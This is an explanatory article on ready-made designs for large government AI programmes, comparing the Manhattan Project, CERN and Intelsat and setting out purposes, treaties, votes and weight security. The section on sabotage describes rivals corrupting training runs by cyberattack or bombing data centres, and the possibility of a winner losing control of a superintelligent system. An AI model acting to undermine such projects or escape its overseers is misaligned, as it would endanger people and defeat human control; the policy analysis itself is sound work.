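# Pre-drafted institutional designs for large state-led AI research programmes

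## What a pre-drafted design is, and what the Manhattan Project and CERN were

Some researchers and policy institutes want governments to have a plan ready for a large public programme to build advanced artificial intelligence. They usually compare the programme to the Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War, or to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva. A pre-drafted design is more specific than either comparison. It is a set of documents, completed before any decision to act, that one or more governments could use to found and run the programme. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, argues for writing the design early because an event may suddenly change political sentiment, and leaders may then set up a project quickly, whether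 or not anybody has worked out what a good one looks like.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. A training run is the computation that produces a model from data. Engineers measure its size in FLOP; one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The run's output is the model's weights, which the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* as just a list of numbers, and anyone who copies that list has the model.

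Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is harder to define. Roughly, it means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, but definitions vary in how much they require. Forethought's 2026 note requires a system to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, though its author concedes that many people mean something much weaker. An earlier Forethought report, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), requires performance equal to the most capable humans on economically relevant cognitive tasks, with no condition about cost. A 2023 essay in TIME quotes a still looser standard, systems that outperform humans at "most economic activities". The definition matters in a treaty because it can affect when a deadline falls. The draft treaty in Forethought's 2026 note gives its members until five years after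 AGI, or until 2045 if that comes sooner, to agree permanent arrangements, and it leaves an expert committee to decide, if necessary, when AGI has arrived.

### What a design contains

A complete design has nine parts:

- a purpose: what the programme is to produce, and what it must leave alone;
- a founding instrument: the treaty, statute, executive order or charter that creates the programme and gives it powers;
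- voting rules: who decides, and by what majority;
- a budget: how much money, from whom, for how many years;
- a compute and site plan: how many chips, in which data centres, on whose territory;
- a staffing plan: who works there, on what terms, and who appoints the head;
- oversight rules: who can halt a training run or hold back a finished model;
- a verification annex: how the parties check one another's commitments without having to take anyone's word;
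- a timetable for the first months, from signature to the first working day and beyond.

Most writing on the subject is much less detailed than this. The essay in TIME is typical of the bare calls for "a CERN for AI". It proposes a Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only body in the world allowed to do high-risk research on advanced AI. A global moratorium would stop everyone else from creating AI with more than a set amount of computing power, and MAGIC would share its breakthroughs once it had shown them to be safe. The essay gives the programme a purpose and exclusivity, the rule that nobody outside it may train models above a set level. It does not specify that level, how the members would vote, what the consortium would cost or who would work there, so a government that supported the proposal would still have no draft agreement to sign.

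Brundage favours a CERN for AI, but he thinks this vagueness is the main thing holding the idea back. In his phrase, it has a low "policy readiness level". He lists what the slogan leaves open: the project's goals, how many and which countries would take part, what would induce companies and states to join, its legal status, how it would make large and small decisions, whether it would start from scratch or build on existing industry, whether it would replace other AI development or run beside it, the order of the steps, and the commercial use of the results. Different answers produce very different institutions, so two people can support the slogan and want incompatible things. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found similar vagueness, with numerous overlapping and competing descriptions of what a CERN for AI would do, which it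 sorted into five separate concepts.

Forethought's note takes the other approach. It names nine founding states, gives the United States 52% of the votes, puts half the data centres on American soil, and ends with a draft treaty in plain English. The note describes itself as "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and offers them so that others have something to criticise. That seems the right attitude to a first draft, because a figure like 52% is easier to argue with than a phrase like "shared governance". A European example is *Building CERN for AI*, which the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, calls an "institutional blueprint". It starts from a call for such a body by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Brundage's plan, which he describes as a sketch, falls somewhere in between. It sets out an order of work: secure chips and data centres first,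 then a plan for safety, then more capable models, then wide distribution.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was organised as a construction programme of the US Army Corps of Engineers, with a weapons laboratory attached. The Corps names its districts after places, and it called this one the Manhattan Engineer District because its first headquarters was on Broadway in New York.

On 17 September 1942 the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon, in charge of the project. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, he moved within two days to obtain the site in Tennessee that became Oak Ridge and won a higher priority rating for the project's materials. A Military Policy Committee oversaw him, with one member each from the Army, the Navy and the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency for wartime science. Vannevar Bush,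 who set up the committee with the help of the Secretary of War, hoped it would also bring scientists closer to the decisions. A Top Policy Group kept broad authority over policy.

The committee barely separated high strategy from routine administration. Arjun Makhijani describes its meeting of 5 May 1943, at which members discussed personnel, technical problems, a study of radioactive poisons, a story to leak to calm local curiosity about the Los Alamos laboratory, and where to use the first bomb. Groves judged every decision by whether it would help produce a bomb in time for the current war. When he took over, four rival methods of separating uranium isotopes were still under consideration, and he insisted on choosing by the end of the year, on less evidence than scientists would normally want.

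The Manhattan Project belonged to the US government, which collaborated with Britain. The official history from the US Army's Office of the Chief of Military History (1985) has a chapter on this collaboration, covering a breakdown in the exchange of information and then the Quebec Agreement between the two governments. The project had no council of member states, and command ran through the US Army.

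Private firms did most of the work on the Manhattan Project. Former US Deputy Secretary of Energy Daniel Poneman, in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, writes that President Roosevelt knew the government lacked the technical and managerial capacity to succeed alone, so he enlisted industrial companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide to work under federal supervision. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) uses the project's own once-secret personnel report, which counts contractors' employees month by month. Their number peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, 22 months after the starting point he uses. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* rounds the peak to 130,000.

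Peak employment understates how many people worked on the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein reads about 610,000 total hires and more than 560,000 departures from a chart that runs to December 1946. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, a fifth of the construction workers turned over every month. He estimates that it took 485,000 people to make the bombs by August 1945, but he assumes one turnover rate for the whole project, so the evidence supports nothing more precise than "about half a million". The Los Alamos group of sites, the best-known part of the project, had a couple of thousand employees at most.

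The Manhattan Project kept its units' work secret from one another as well as from outsiders. Managers gave workers information only on a "need to know basis", Wellerstein told Live Science for *What was the Manhattan Project?*, and most of the workforce did not know what they were making. Oak Ridge had a population of 75,000 by the end of the war and did not appear on maps. There were still leaks, rumours and spies.

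The Manhattan Project had cost about $1.75 billion by the end of August 1945, and the total reached $2.19 billion only in December 1946. The Department of Energy is therefore slightly off in giving the usual figure of $2.2 billion as the cost by the end of the war. Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944. These figures come from a monthly table in *The New World*, the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, with the August 1945 total found by adding up the rows. A reader copied out the table beneath Wellerstein's post.

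How the money was spent matters more for anyone using the project as a model. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, breaks down $1.89 billion of spending to the end of 1945, about $30 billion in 2012 money. Some 80% went on the plants that made the fissile uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and 4% on Los Alamos. Nearly three quarters of the total went on plant rather than operations, so the project spent more on factories than on science. Wellerstein argues from this that Germany was never close to a bomb, because it never began the industrial work, even though its physicists were not far behind.

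The Manhattan Project had no agreed ending. Thousands of workers left after Japan surrendered, and the organisation shrank for more than a year while Congress argued over what should replace it. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over on 1 January 1947. Its functions passed to the Energy Research and Development Administration in 1974 and to the Department of Energy three years later. Because of this succession, Poneman says the project in a sense still exists.

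### CERN

CERN was created by a treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). An interim council prepared the text, and a conference approved it that year. Twelve European states took part in the conference, including Yugoslavia, according to the copy on the Dutch government's legal portal, Overheid.nl. The convention came into force in September 1954. This required ratification by seven states that together accounted for at least 75% of the contributions, and Switzerland, as the host, had to be one of them.

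The convention is a good example of a short founding document, with twenty articles and a financial protocol. Article II confines the organisation to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", bars it from military work and obliges it to publish its results or make them generally available. The article also specifies the machines, including a synchro-cyclotron of 600 million electronvolts. Adding a new programme requires the votes of two thirds of all member states, so the management cannot expand into other work on its own. A member may withhold information if it considers that sharing it would harm its own security.

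The Council governs CERN, and each member state sends up to two delegates. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, one represents the government and the other represents the country's scientists. Each state has one vote. Most decisions require a simple majority of those voting, but approving the budget requires two thirds of those voting, choosing a Director-General requires two thirds of all member states, and admitting a new state requires unanimity. In practice, the Council seeks near-consensus. The Director-General and the staff may not take instructions from any government, including their own.

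CERN's convention sets each member state's share of contributions by its average net national income over the latest three years with available statistics. CERN's table for 2026 lists 25 member states paying a total of 1.23 billion Swiss francs. Germany pays 20.4%, the United Kingdom 15.1% and France 13.0%. Estonia pays 0.17% but has the same vote in the Council as Germany. A state whose arrears exceed two years' contributions loses its vote unless the Council excuses it.

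"One state, one vote" is therefore accurate for the Council, but the size of a state's contribution matters in the Finance Committee, which makes recommendations to the Council. According to the cover sheet of CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), the committee's approval of the report required a majority of the states voting and at least 51% of all contributions. On the 2026 scale, Germany, Britain and France together hold 48.5%, just short of a veto, and would have one with a fourth member as small as Slovakia. Designers who cite CERN as proof that large payers will accept equal votes should know about this contribution threshold.

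CERN employs few of the scientists who use it. CERN (2017) counted about 3,200 employed personnel and about 13,000 associated scientists, engineers and technicians, who belong to institutions in their home countries and come to use the machines. CERN also tracks how its purchasing is distributed among member states. Its *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* defines a "return coefficient" as a state's share of the value of supply contracts divided by its share of the budget. A state with a coefficient below 1.00 counts as poorly balanced.

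CERN's convention included rules for leaving from the start. No member could give notice of withdrawal until the convention had been in force for seven years, which gave the builders of the first accelerators some security. Since then, a member can leave at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice, subject to any minimum period it has accepted for a particular programme. CERN dissolves if fewer than five members remain, or earlier if the members agree. The host state then winds it up.

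| | Manhattan Project | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An atomic bomb in time for use in the war | Fundamental research on high-energy particles |
| Owner | The US government, through the Army Corps of Engineers | An international organisation with its own legal personality |
| Members | One state, with Britain as a partner | 25 member states in 2026, plus associates |
| Secrecy | Need-to-know rules between units; towns that did not appear on maps | Open publication and no military work; states may keep back security information |
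| Money | $2.19 billion to December 1946, from the US government | 1.23 billion Swiss francs from members in 2026, in shares that follow national income |
| Contractors | Industrial firms did most of the work under federal supervision | Firms sell supplies and services; CERN tracks each state's return |
| How work ends | No agreed ending; a civilian commission took over in 1947 | Rules for withdrawal and dissolution in the founding treaty |

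### Where both comparisons fail

Companies already build frontier AI models, whereas no company had a business in atomic bombs when Groves took command of the Manhattan Project, and the government could hire DuPont to make something it did not otherwise sell. Poneman points out that the main actors, intellectual property and investment in AI are all private, and concludes that any simple use of the Manhattan Project as a template breaks down quickly. He still thinks some of its legacy is useful, chiefly the national laboratories and their long practice in protecting secrets. CERN has the same limitation as a template. No private industry was running accelerators for profit when its treaty came into force, so the treaty has no clause on how to deal with one. The treaty requires CERN's laboratories to cooperate with national ones and avoid duplicating their work, but it does not require members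 to stop any work of their own or give CERN exclusivity.

According to the London institute Chatham House, a CERN-like body devoted to AI safety would probably not control the most capable systems itself. It would depend on companies for information about them, and those companies have commercial reasons to withhold their data and designs. Its staff would learn of problems late, and good researchers might prefer to work where the newest models are. A programme that built its own frontier models would avoid some of these problems, but it would have to compete with the firms, buy them out or hire them.

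Some authors prefer other models to the Manhattan Project and CERN. Forethought argues that people will use AGI mainly for commercial purposes rather than military or scientific ones, and proposes Intelsat, the international organisation that once owned the global satellite communications system. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* would keep the work inside one or more corporations, with shareholders from many countries and a framework of government rules. It argues that this is more practical than copying the Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is close. These models would still need a written design, since even a corporate one has to settle who votes and who can stop a training run.

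The other failure is that a trained model can be stolen whole, whereas a spy who stole the physics of the bomb still had to build one. Wellerstein mentions estimates that the Soviet Union, whose spies had reached the American project, used about 600,000 people to make its own. The factories that took 80% of the American money were also a barrier, because any rival had to build them too. Whoever steals a model's weights needs chips to run them but can skip the training run. CERN is no more help as a precedent. It can publish everything because its papers don't give readers a particle accelerator. Chatham House adds that outside researchers may need to be able to copy a model to evaluate it properly, and copies could then spread before anyone has tested them adequately.

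Neither institution's information rules can therefore be adopted unchanged. Publishing the weights on CERN's open terms would give the model away. Groves's secrecy rules would protect them, but Brundage warns that hiding the whole project would cut it off from outside technical criticism and could look to other countries like an attempt to race ahead. He would keep the weights secret and the project public, but neither the Army's practice nor CERN's convention offers ready-made text for that combination.

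## What the programme would be for

A programme's purpose determines whether it has to keep its model weights secret. A programme that lends computing time to universities has no frontier model to protect, while one that races to build AGI has to guard its weights above almost everything else. Purpose also determines most other parts of a design, including who can join, how the programme deals with companies, and whether anyone outside it has to stop work.

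The phrase "CERN for AI" covers several purposes. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, traces it to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who suggested the idea at a summit there in 2017. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes versions that would supply computing resources to any large AI project, train frontier models, apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medicine, or study safety. American proposals for a race to AGI usually invoke the Manhattan Project instead. The table groups these proposals under four purposes and gives the design each implies.

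| Purpose | Members | Security | What it needs from companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared compute for science | Any state that pays | Ordinary for a research body | Chips and services, at a price |
| Safety research | Broad, with limits on who handles borrowed models | High around those models | Access to their best models |
| A frontier model for states that lack one | States that trust one another with a powerful model | High, with assured access for every member | Staff and know-how, or a licence; companies remain rivals |
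| Building AGI first, or exclusively | One state for a race; all the leading AI states for a monopoly | As high as possible | Work under contract in a race; an end to their own frontier training under a monopoly |

### Shared compute for science

Europe already has a programme of this kind, the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). According to *Compute for Good*, its members are the European Commission, 35 states and three private partners, and its budget for 2021 to 2027 is around €7 billion, or about €1 billion a year. The budget pays for supercomputing in general and quantum computing as well as AI.

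This is the easiest of the four designs to draft. The members have to agree on who pays and which projects get time on the machines. Researchers can stay at their own universities, as most of CERN's do, and publish what they find. Nobody has to give up work elsewhere, so the agreement needs very little verification. The drawback is that members gain no say over the frontier models that companies build.

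The EU's newer scheme, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), grew out of Ursula von der Leyen's larger promise of a European AI Research Council. The council would pool resources much as CERN does, according to her pledge, which is quoted in the Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*. The Commission then announced RAISE in its AI Continent Action Plan. Its October 2025 strategy for AI in science describes RAISE as a virtual institute that brings together computing power, data, researchers and funding. The Commission opened a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research budget.

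Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, complained in Science Business that the Commission was "playing with words". Their direct targets were the AI Gigafactories, a planned series of supercomputers, and AI for Science, largely a bundle of research grants. They listed six attributes that they think made CERN succeed:

- a founding treaty between states;
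- independence from industry, from any single state and from bodies such as the Commission, with public money only;
- a scientific and a political delegate from each member;
- large, stable funding over decades;
- one physical centre;
- researchers who come for a time and take what they learn home.

RAISE could plausibly meet only the last attribute on this list, and only if its grants move researchers between countries. It has no treaty to bind states to fund it or give them seats for delegates. The Commission launched it and funds it from a research budget that runs out in 2027. As a virtual institute, it has no physical centre.

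That is a harsh test for a scheme that mainly helps scientists use AI as a tool. Laboratories can reach computers over a network, so they need a single site less than physicists who had to share one accelerator. But Hoos and Irgens want a centre that would restore Europe's "technological sovereignty", and for that purpose their complaint seems fair. In *The RAISE trilemma*, the Centre for Future Generations warns that without focus the scheme could end up "being everything and nothing at once". It recommends a central hub for foundational research, surrounded by a network of mission-driven programmes. However, the think tank does not narrow the focus in a separate submission, where it hopes RAISE will spread AI tools through science, make AI more trustworthy, build a European industry, attract talent and establish European sovereignty.

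### Safety research

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and the international fusion reactor ITER. It would have a great deal of compute, its own engineers, and access to advanced models through agreements with the companies that make them. Its researchers would work on making AI systems reliable and harder to misuse. The argument for public money is that safety research is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, so by default too few people pay.

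Ho and colleagues expect the US and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to lead the project at first, because countries differ in how seriously they take the risks. Membership should widen later so that developers elsewhere accept the results. The project would publish what it learns about safety, while members could own its other commercial inventions jointly or license them cheaply.

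They see two main difficulties. The first is that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see how the newest systems are made and influence the people making them. Joint appointments could reduce this loss. The second, harder one, which Chatham House raised, is access to the companies' models. A researcher with enough access could copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its outputs, or work out how the company built it.

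How much access the project needs depends on the research. Researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities through an ordinary interface, by sending requests and reading the answers. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, requires the weights, but perhaps not those of the latest and most sensitive model. A drafter could therefore set out a schedule of access levels, with stricter rules for staff who handle weights.

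Ho and colleagues leave open whether the project would be the best way to advance safety. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they were well placed to know how reluctant companies might be to give the project access to their models. If they are right about access, the agreement with the companies matters more than the treaty between the states, because a safety institute without good models to study would not achieve much, even with thirty members.

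### A frontier model for states that lack one

In June 2026 the US government gave other countries a practical reason to want their own model. Anthropic began releasing Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. A US official confirmed that the order was an export control directive from the Commerce Department.

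Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, Americans included, and left its other models running. The company said the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic described the problem as narrow. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, reports that the company called the order disproportionate. The Estonian outlet am.ee reports in *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) that the company had received only verbal information about the flaw and was trying to restore access.

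The National Law Review calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The episode is weaker evidence of a policy against allies, since the stated concern was a security flaw and American customers lost the models too. But a foreign government that relied on Fable 5 would still have lost it, without notice or a vote on the decision. According to am.ee, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, said the episode raised the issue of technological sovereignty and pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips.

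The demand for independence predates the June order. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) calls for a joint effort by "bridge powers", capable states that could pool their resources rather than rely on the leading AI powers. It argues that this would preserve their sovereignty and give them more influence over global AI rules. They might also find customers in valuable industries that want AI tools they can control and trust, which countries with strong courts and data protection could supply. In its own report, the Centre for Future Generations judges that competing in large general-purpose models is too expensive for any one European government or company. In the RAND report *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, Giambertoni (2026) calls European scepticism about dependence on the United States a legitimate response to an accumulated imbalance.

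A cheaper option is the Frontier AI Collaborative, which Ho and colleagues also describe. This partnership between governments and companies could buy access to frontier systems instead of building them. It would aim to help countries that the market serves badly, where models may handle the local language poorly or cost too much. It could negotiate for many countries together, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does with drug makers. For poor countries this may be more useful than a new laboratory, although Ho and colleagues caution that shortcomings in schools, infrastructure and local businesses are often larger obstacles than lack of access.

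A purchase contract would not have helped in June 2026, however, because Anthropic obeyed the order and its customers had no copy of the model. A state that wants protection against a cut-off needs the weights on territory it controls and enough compute to run them. Even then it would probably depend on foreign chips. Ho and colleagues note that a few countries hold most of the cloud industry and the semiconductor supply chain.

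Giving each member its own copy of the model creates a different danger, because each copy could be stolen or misused. Ho and colleagues think such a body might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admit only those that accept common rules. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests an intermediate arrangement in which licensed organisations offer access to the model within their own countries or adapt it to particular uses. A design for this purpose therefore has to specify who holds a copy and whether the host state can lawfully switch off the other copies.

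### Comparing what the purposes are worth

RAND offers a method for choosing between versions of a CERN for AI. It suggests assessing each of its five concepts with Porter's five forces. This is a business-school tool for judging how much value an organisation can keep in a given market. The five forces are:

- rivalry among existing competitors;
- the threat of new entrants;
- the threat of substitutes;
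- the bargaining power of suppliers;
- the bargaining power of buyers.

Stronger forces make it harder for a newcomer to do well. RAND wants to use them to compare the value of the five concepts and to find the coordination and implementation problems each would face. This is useful because supporters tend to describe what a programme would do for its members and pay less attention to why anyone would choose it over what they can already buy.

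A rough application to the purposes above, which is not RAND's own, shows how much the answers can differ. A public frontier model would face established companies with large revenues, a few powerful chip suppliers, and buyers who could keep using a commercial model if it was better. Free models would be a substitute for some uses. New competitors would also keep arriving if training costs keep falling. Ho and colleagues cite research from 2022 and 2023 suggesting that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years.

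A safety project would have fewer direct rivals, because public goods earn little profit. But the few companies that hold the models it needs would have leverage over it. Shared compute for science looks safer than either, because it has willing users and does not need to beat the best commercial model. It would still buy chips from the same suppliers and compete with commercial cloud services.

The frontier model is the hardest to justify on market grounds, but that test suits firms better than states. A government may pay for a second-best model to have one that nobody else can switch off. A drafter who wants a public frontier model should state that reason openly and budget for a loss. The centre's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* instead envisages revenue from commercial research, with dividends to participating countries and companies, which makes its case depend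 much more on beating the market.

### Building AGI first

Porter's method does not help with a programme meant to win a contest between states. The best-known official proposal for such a programme came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first of the 32 recommendations in its annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" (quoted in MeriTalk, a news site on government technology) to race to and acquire AGI. The report defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a more demanding standard than most definitions set.

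The Commission's report recommends that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and fund those contracts. It also recommends that the Secretary of Defense give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority in the US system for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others. The Manhattan Project set precedents for both, with its industrial contracts and its priority rating for materials.

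The recommendation gives very little detail about the programme's design. It includes a purpose, a way of hiring companies and a claim on scarce materials, but no budget figure, no rule on who could halt a training run, and no account of what the government would do with AGI. The Manhattan Project could postpone such questions until the war ended, but a programme to build a system better than people at every task could not safely postpone them that long.

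### One facility for the whole world

The opposite approach is to stop the race by allowing only one organisation to develop the most advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, expand on the consortium proposed in a TIME essay. Only MAGIC could train models above a compute threshold, for which they suggested 10^24 FLOP in 2023. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, would remain legal everywhere.

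To enforce the threshold, member states would first require cloud companies to block training runs above it, and would check that other members did the same. Later they would also monitor AI chips, possibly through a directory of owners, and restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not join or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues also suggest a version with two thresholds. Training runs above the lower one would face audits and closer monitoring, and those above the higher one would be banned by default.

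MAGIC would first try to build models that matched existing capabilities and were provably safe. It would then move slowly to more capable ones, and stop if it could not show that they were safe. Staff would work in separate compartments on systems with no internet connection, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. The facility would be in a neutral, stable country; Hausenloy and colleagues give Singapore as an example. Its first benefits would be scientific discoveries, such as medical advances, which it could share with all members at little cost.

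They acknowledge some weaknesses. One institution might make slower progress on safety than many groups trying different methods, so they allow for a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though this would be somewhat less secure. Wide membership would strengthen the ban but make secrets harder to keep, so they would let many countries join the moratorium but few take part in the most sensitive research. A fixed compute limit would become less effective as methods improved, because a model below the limit could do what once required one above it. They would therefore lower the limit over time. That would bring more ordinary research under the ban, and an annex would have to specify who may lower the limit and on what evidence.

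The largest gap is political, since Hausenloy and colleagues do not examine whether states would agree to a moratorium or what laws would enforce it. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans and build a treaty on them. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* proposes an inspectorate before any laboratory. Forethought's Intelsat-style proposal lies between a national race and a worldwide monopoly.

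### The sabotage objection

A national race needs no foreign consent, but other countries may try to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would frighten its rivals. The state might succeed and dominate them, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. A rival that feared either outcome would have reason to act before the project finished, by spying on it, corrupting its training runs through cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centres.

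They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. On this view, a Manhattan Project for AI would defeat its own purpose, because its data centres would be large and visible and a public commitment to get there first would make clear to rivals what they stood to lose.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, starts from the assumptions of the race's supporters and reaches a similar conclusion. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this, then the United States has a reason to race, but China has an equally strong reason to stop it from winning, by force if necessary. Racing also leaves less time for testing, which raises the risk that the winner loses control of the system. Even if the winner kept control, democracy at home could be threatened,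 because whoever commanded the system would hold enormous power.

Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that both hold back and races only because it doubts that the other will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If they are right, reliable verification could change what governments choose. Verification would matter much less in a prisoner's dilemma, unless cheating also brought a penalty.

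Those who favour a race reply that holding back is also dangerous. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners behind the 2024 recommendation, argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. If China would build AGI anyway, an American pause would give it the advantage. Supporters can also question the threat of sabotage. A cyberattack might delay a project by only a few months, and a missile strike on American data centres would risk war with a nuclear power. A rival would have to judge, without full information, when the project was close enough to justify that risk. The United States could also harden its sites or spread them out.

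This reply weakens the comparison with nuclear deterrence more than it weakens the objection. The possibility that a frightened government might try sabotage is enough to make a race unstable. Hardening and dispersing data centres would also take time and money that the leaders of a hurried project would rather spend on training. The supporters have a stronger argument when they doubt that a rival would hold back without checks. But the case for a crash programme rests on the winner gaining a very large military advantage, and a larger advantage gives the rival a stronger motive to interfere. A national design therefore has to cover how to build AGI, how to defend the data centres, and what the government is prepared to promise its rivals.

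## Founding law, members and votes

A government that wants to make binding promises to partners or rivals has to choose a legal form for them. The form affects how soon a programme can start, how easily a later government can undo it, and whether the programme can stop companies from training their own models.

### The legal routes

| Route | Speed | Durability | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Slow; CERN's took more than a year from signature to entry into force | High; members usually have to give notice before they leave | Binds states, including to stop work of their own; usually needs national laws to reach companies |
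| Interim agreement | Fast; it can take effect on signature | Uncertain; it lasts until the members replace it | Similar to a treaty, within what governments can already do under their own laws |
| National statute | Months or years | High; only another statute can repeal it | Money, a new agency and bans on private training, in one country only |
| Executive order | Days | Low; the next president can revoke it | Directs existing agencies and money; no new powers over companies |
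| EU consortium | Months, once the states agree | Fairly high; it has its own legal personality | Owns property, hires staff and runs computers; cannot regulate anyone |

In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present. Even then, Congress would probably have to pass a law before the government could punish a company for training a model above the treaty's limit. Many other members would also need to pass laws. A treaty that gives the programme exclusivity should therefore come with a model statute for each member to pass.

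Governments can avoid some of the delay by signing a short interim agreement that takes effect at once and promising to negotiate a permanent one. But the temporary rules may stay in place for a long time. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade took effect provisionally in 1948 and was still in force when the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

A national statute is the most powerful founding instrument within one country. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian commission to take over from the Manhattan Project and gave that commission ownership of the country's fissile material. A single similar law could give an AI programme both its budget and its exclusivity, but it would not bind foreign governments.

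A president can sign an executive order in a day. The order can reorganise agencies and direct money that Congress has already approved, but it cannot raise new money or give the president powers over companies beyond those already in law. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against Harry Truman after he seized the country's steel mills by executive order. An order founding an AI programme could make demands of AI companies only under an existing law, such as the Defense Production Act.

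The European route is the European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a legal form the EU created in 2022. At least three member states must apply together, and the European Commission sets up the consortium by a decision. Its statutes must specify what members contribute and how they vote.

A drafter can combine these routes. A US-led programme could start under an executive order and sign an interim agreement with its partners some months later, with the statute and the treaty to follow. Each early text must then specify what replaces it and when.

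### How Intelsat worked

Intelsat is the best-known organisation to have started on interim terms and later moved to permanent ones. It began with two agreements that opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964. Governments signed the main one. The second, which covered money and operations, was signed by either governments or the telecommunications bodies they named. The United States named Comsat, a private company that Congress had authorised two years earlier and that also managed the satellite system. The US government treated the main text as an executive agreement, so it did not have to wait for Senate approval.

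Votes on the governing committee were proportional to each member's share of the investment. Comsat, the American member, started with 61%. New members could together take up to 17% of the total, and existing shares would shrink in proportion, so Comsat's share could not fall below about 50.6% while the interim rules lasted. Comsat could therefore outvote everyone else on ordinary business. On a list of important matters, a proposal needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's vote, or 73.5% at the start. Comsat could block these proposals but needed other members' support to pass them.

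The 1964 agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969 and set a target of bringing them into force a year later. The definitive agreements opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect in February 1973, three years late. The interim rules applied until then.

Intelsat's definitive agreements tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board of governors. An important decision required either four governors who together held two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their shares. The United States could no longer block every decision by itself. As other countries' traffic grew, the American share kept falling, to about a fifth by the late 1990s. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

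This example appeals to drafters because the United States started on terms it controlled and later gave up that control by agreement. But circumstances helped, because satellites did not make the United States powerful enough to ignore the other members, who were also the system's customers. A country that controlled the first AGI might have much less reason to renegotiate.

### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

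Forethought bases its proposal on Intelsat's weighted votes and interim term. Its author thinks most of the benefit of an international project comes from giving it a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. A developer without close rivals could slow down at dangerous moments, and the author thinks even a pause of a few months could be very valuable.

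The note compares this arrangement with three others. A project run by the United States alone would be less bureaucratic and might keep secrets better, but nobody outside the country could restrain it. Regulated private companies would probably innovate more, with a greater risk of racing. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but the author considers it less feasible.

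The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence through Five Eyes, and the other four are important to the supply of advanced chips. Forethought admits that the list is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give other countries a real say over AGI.

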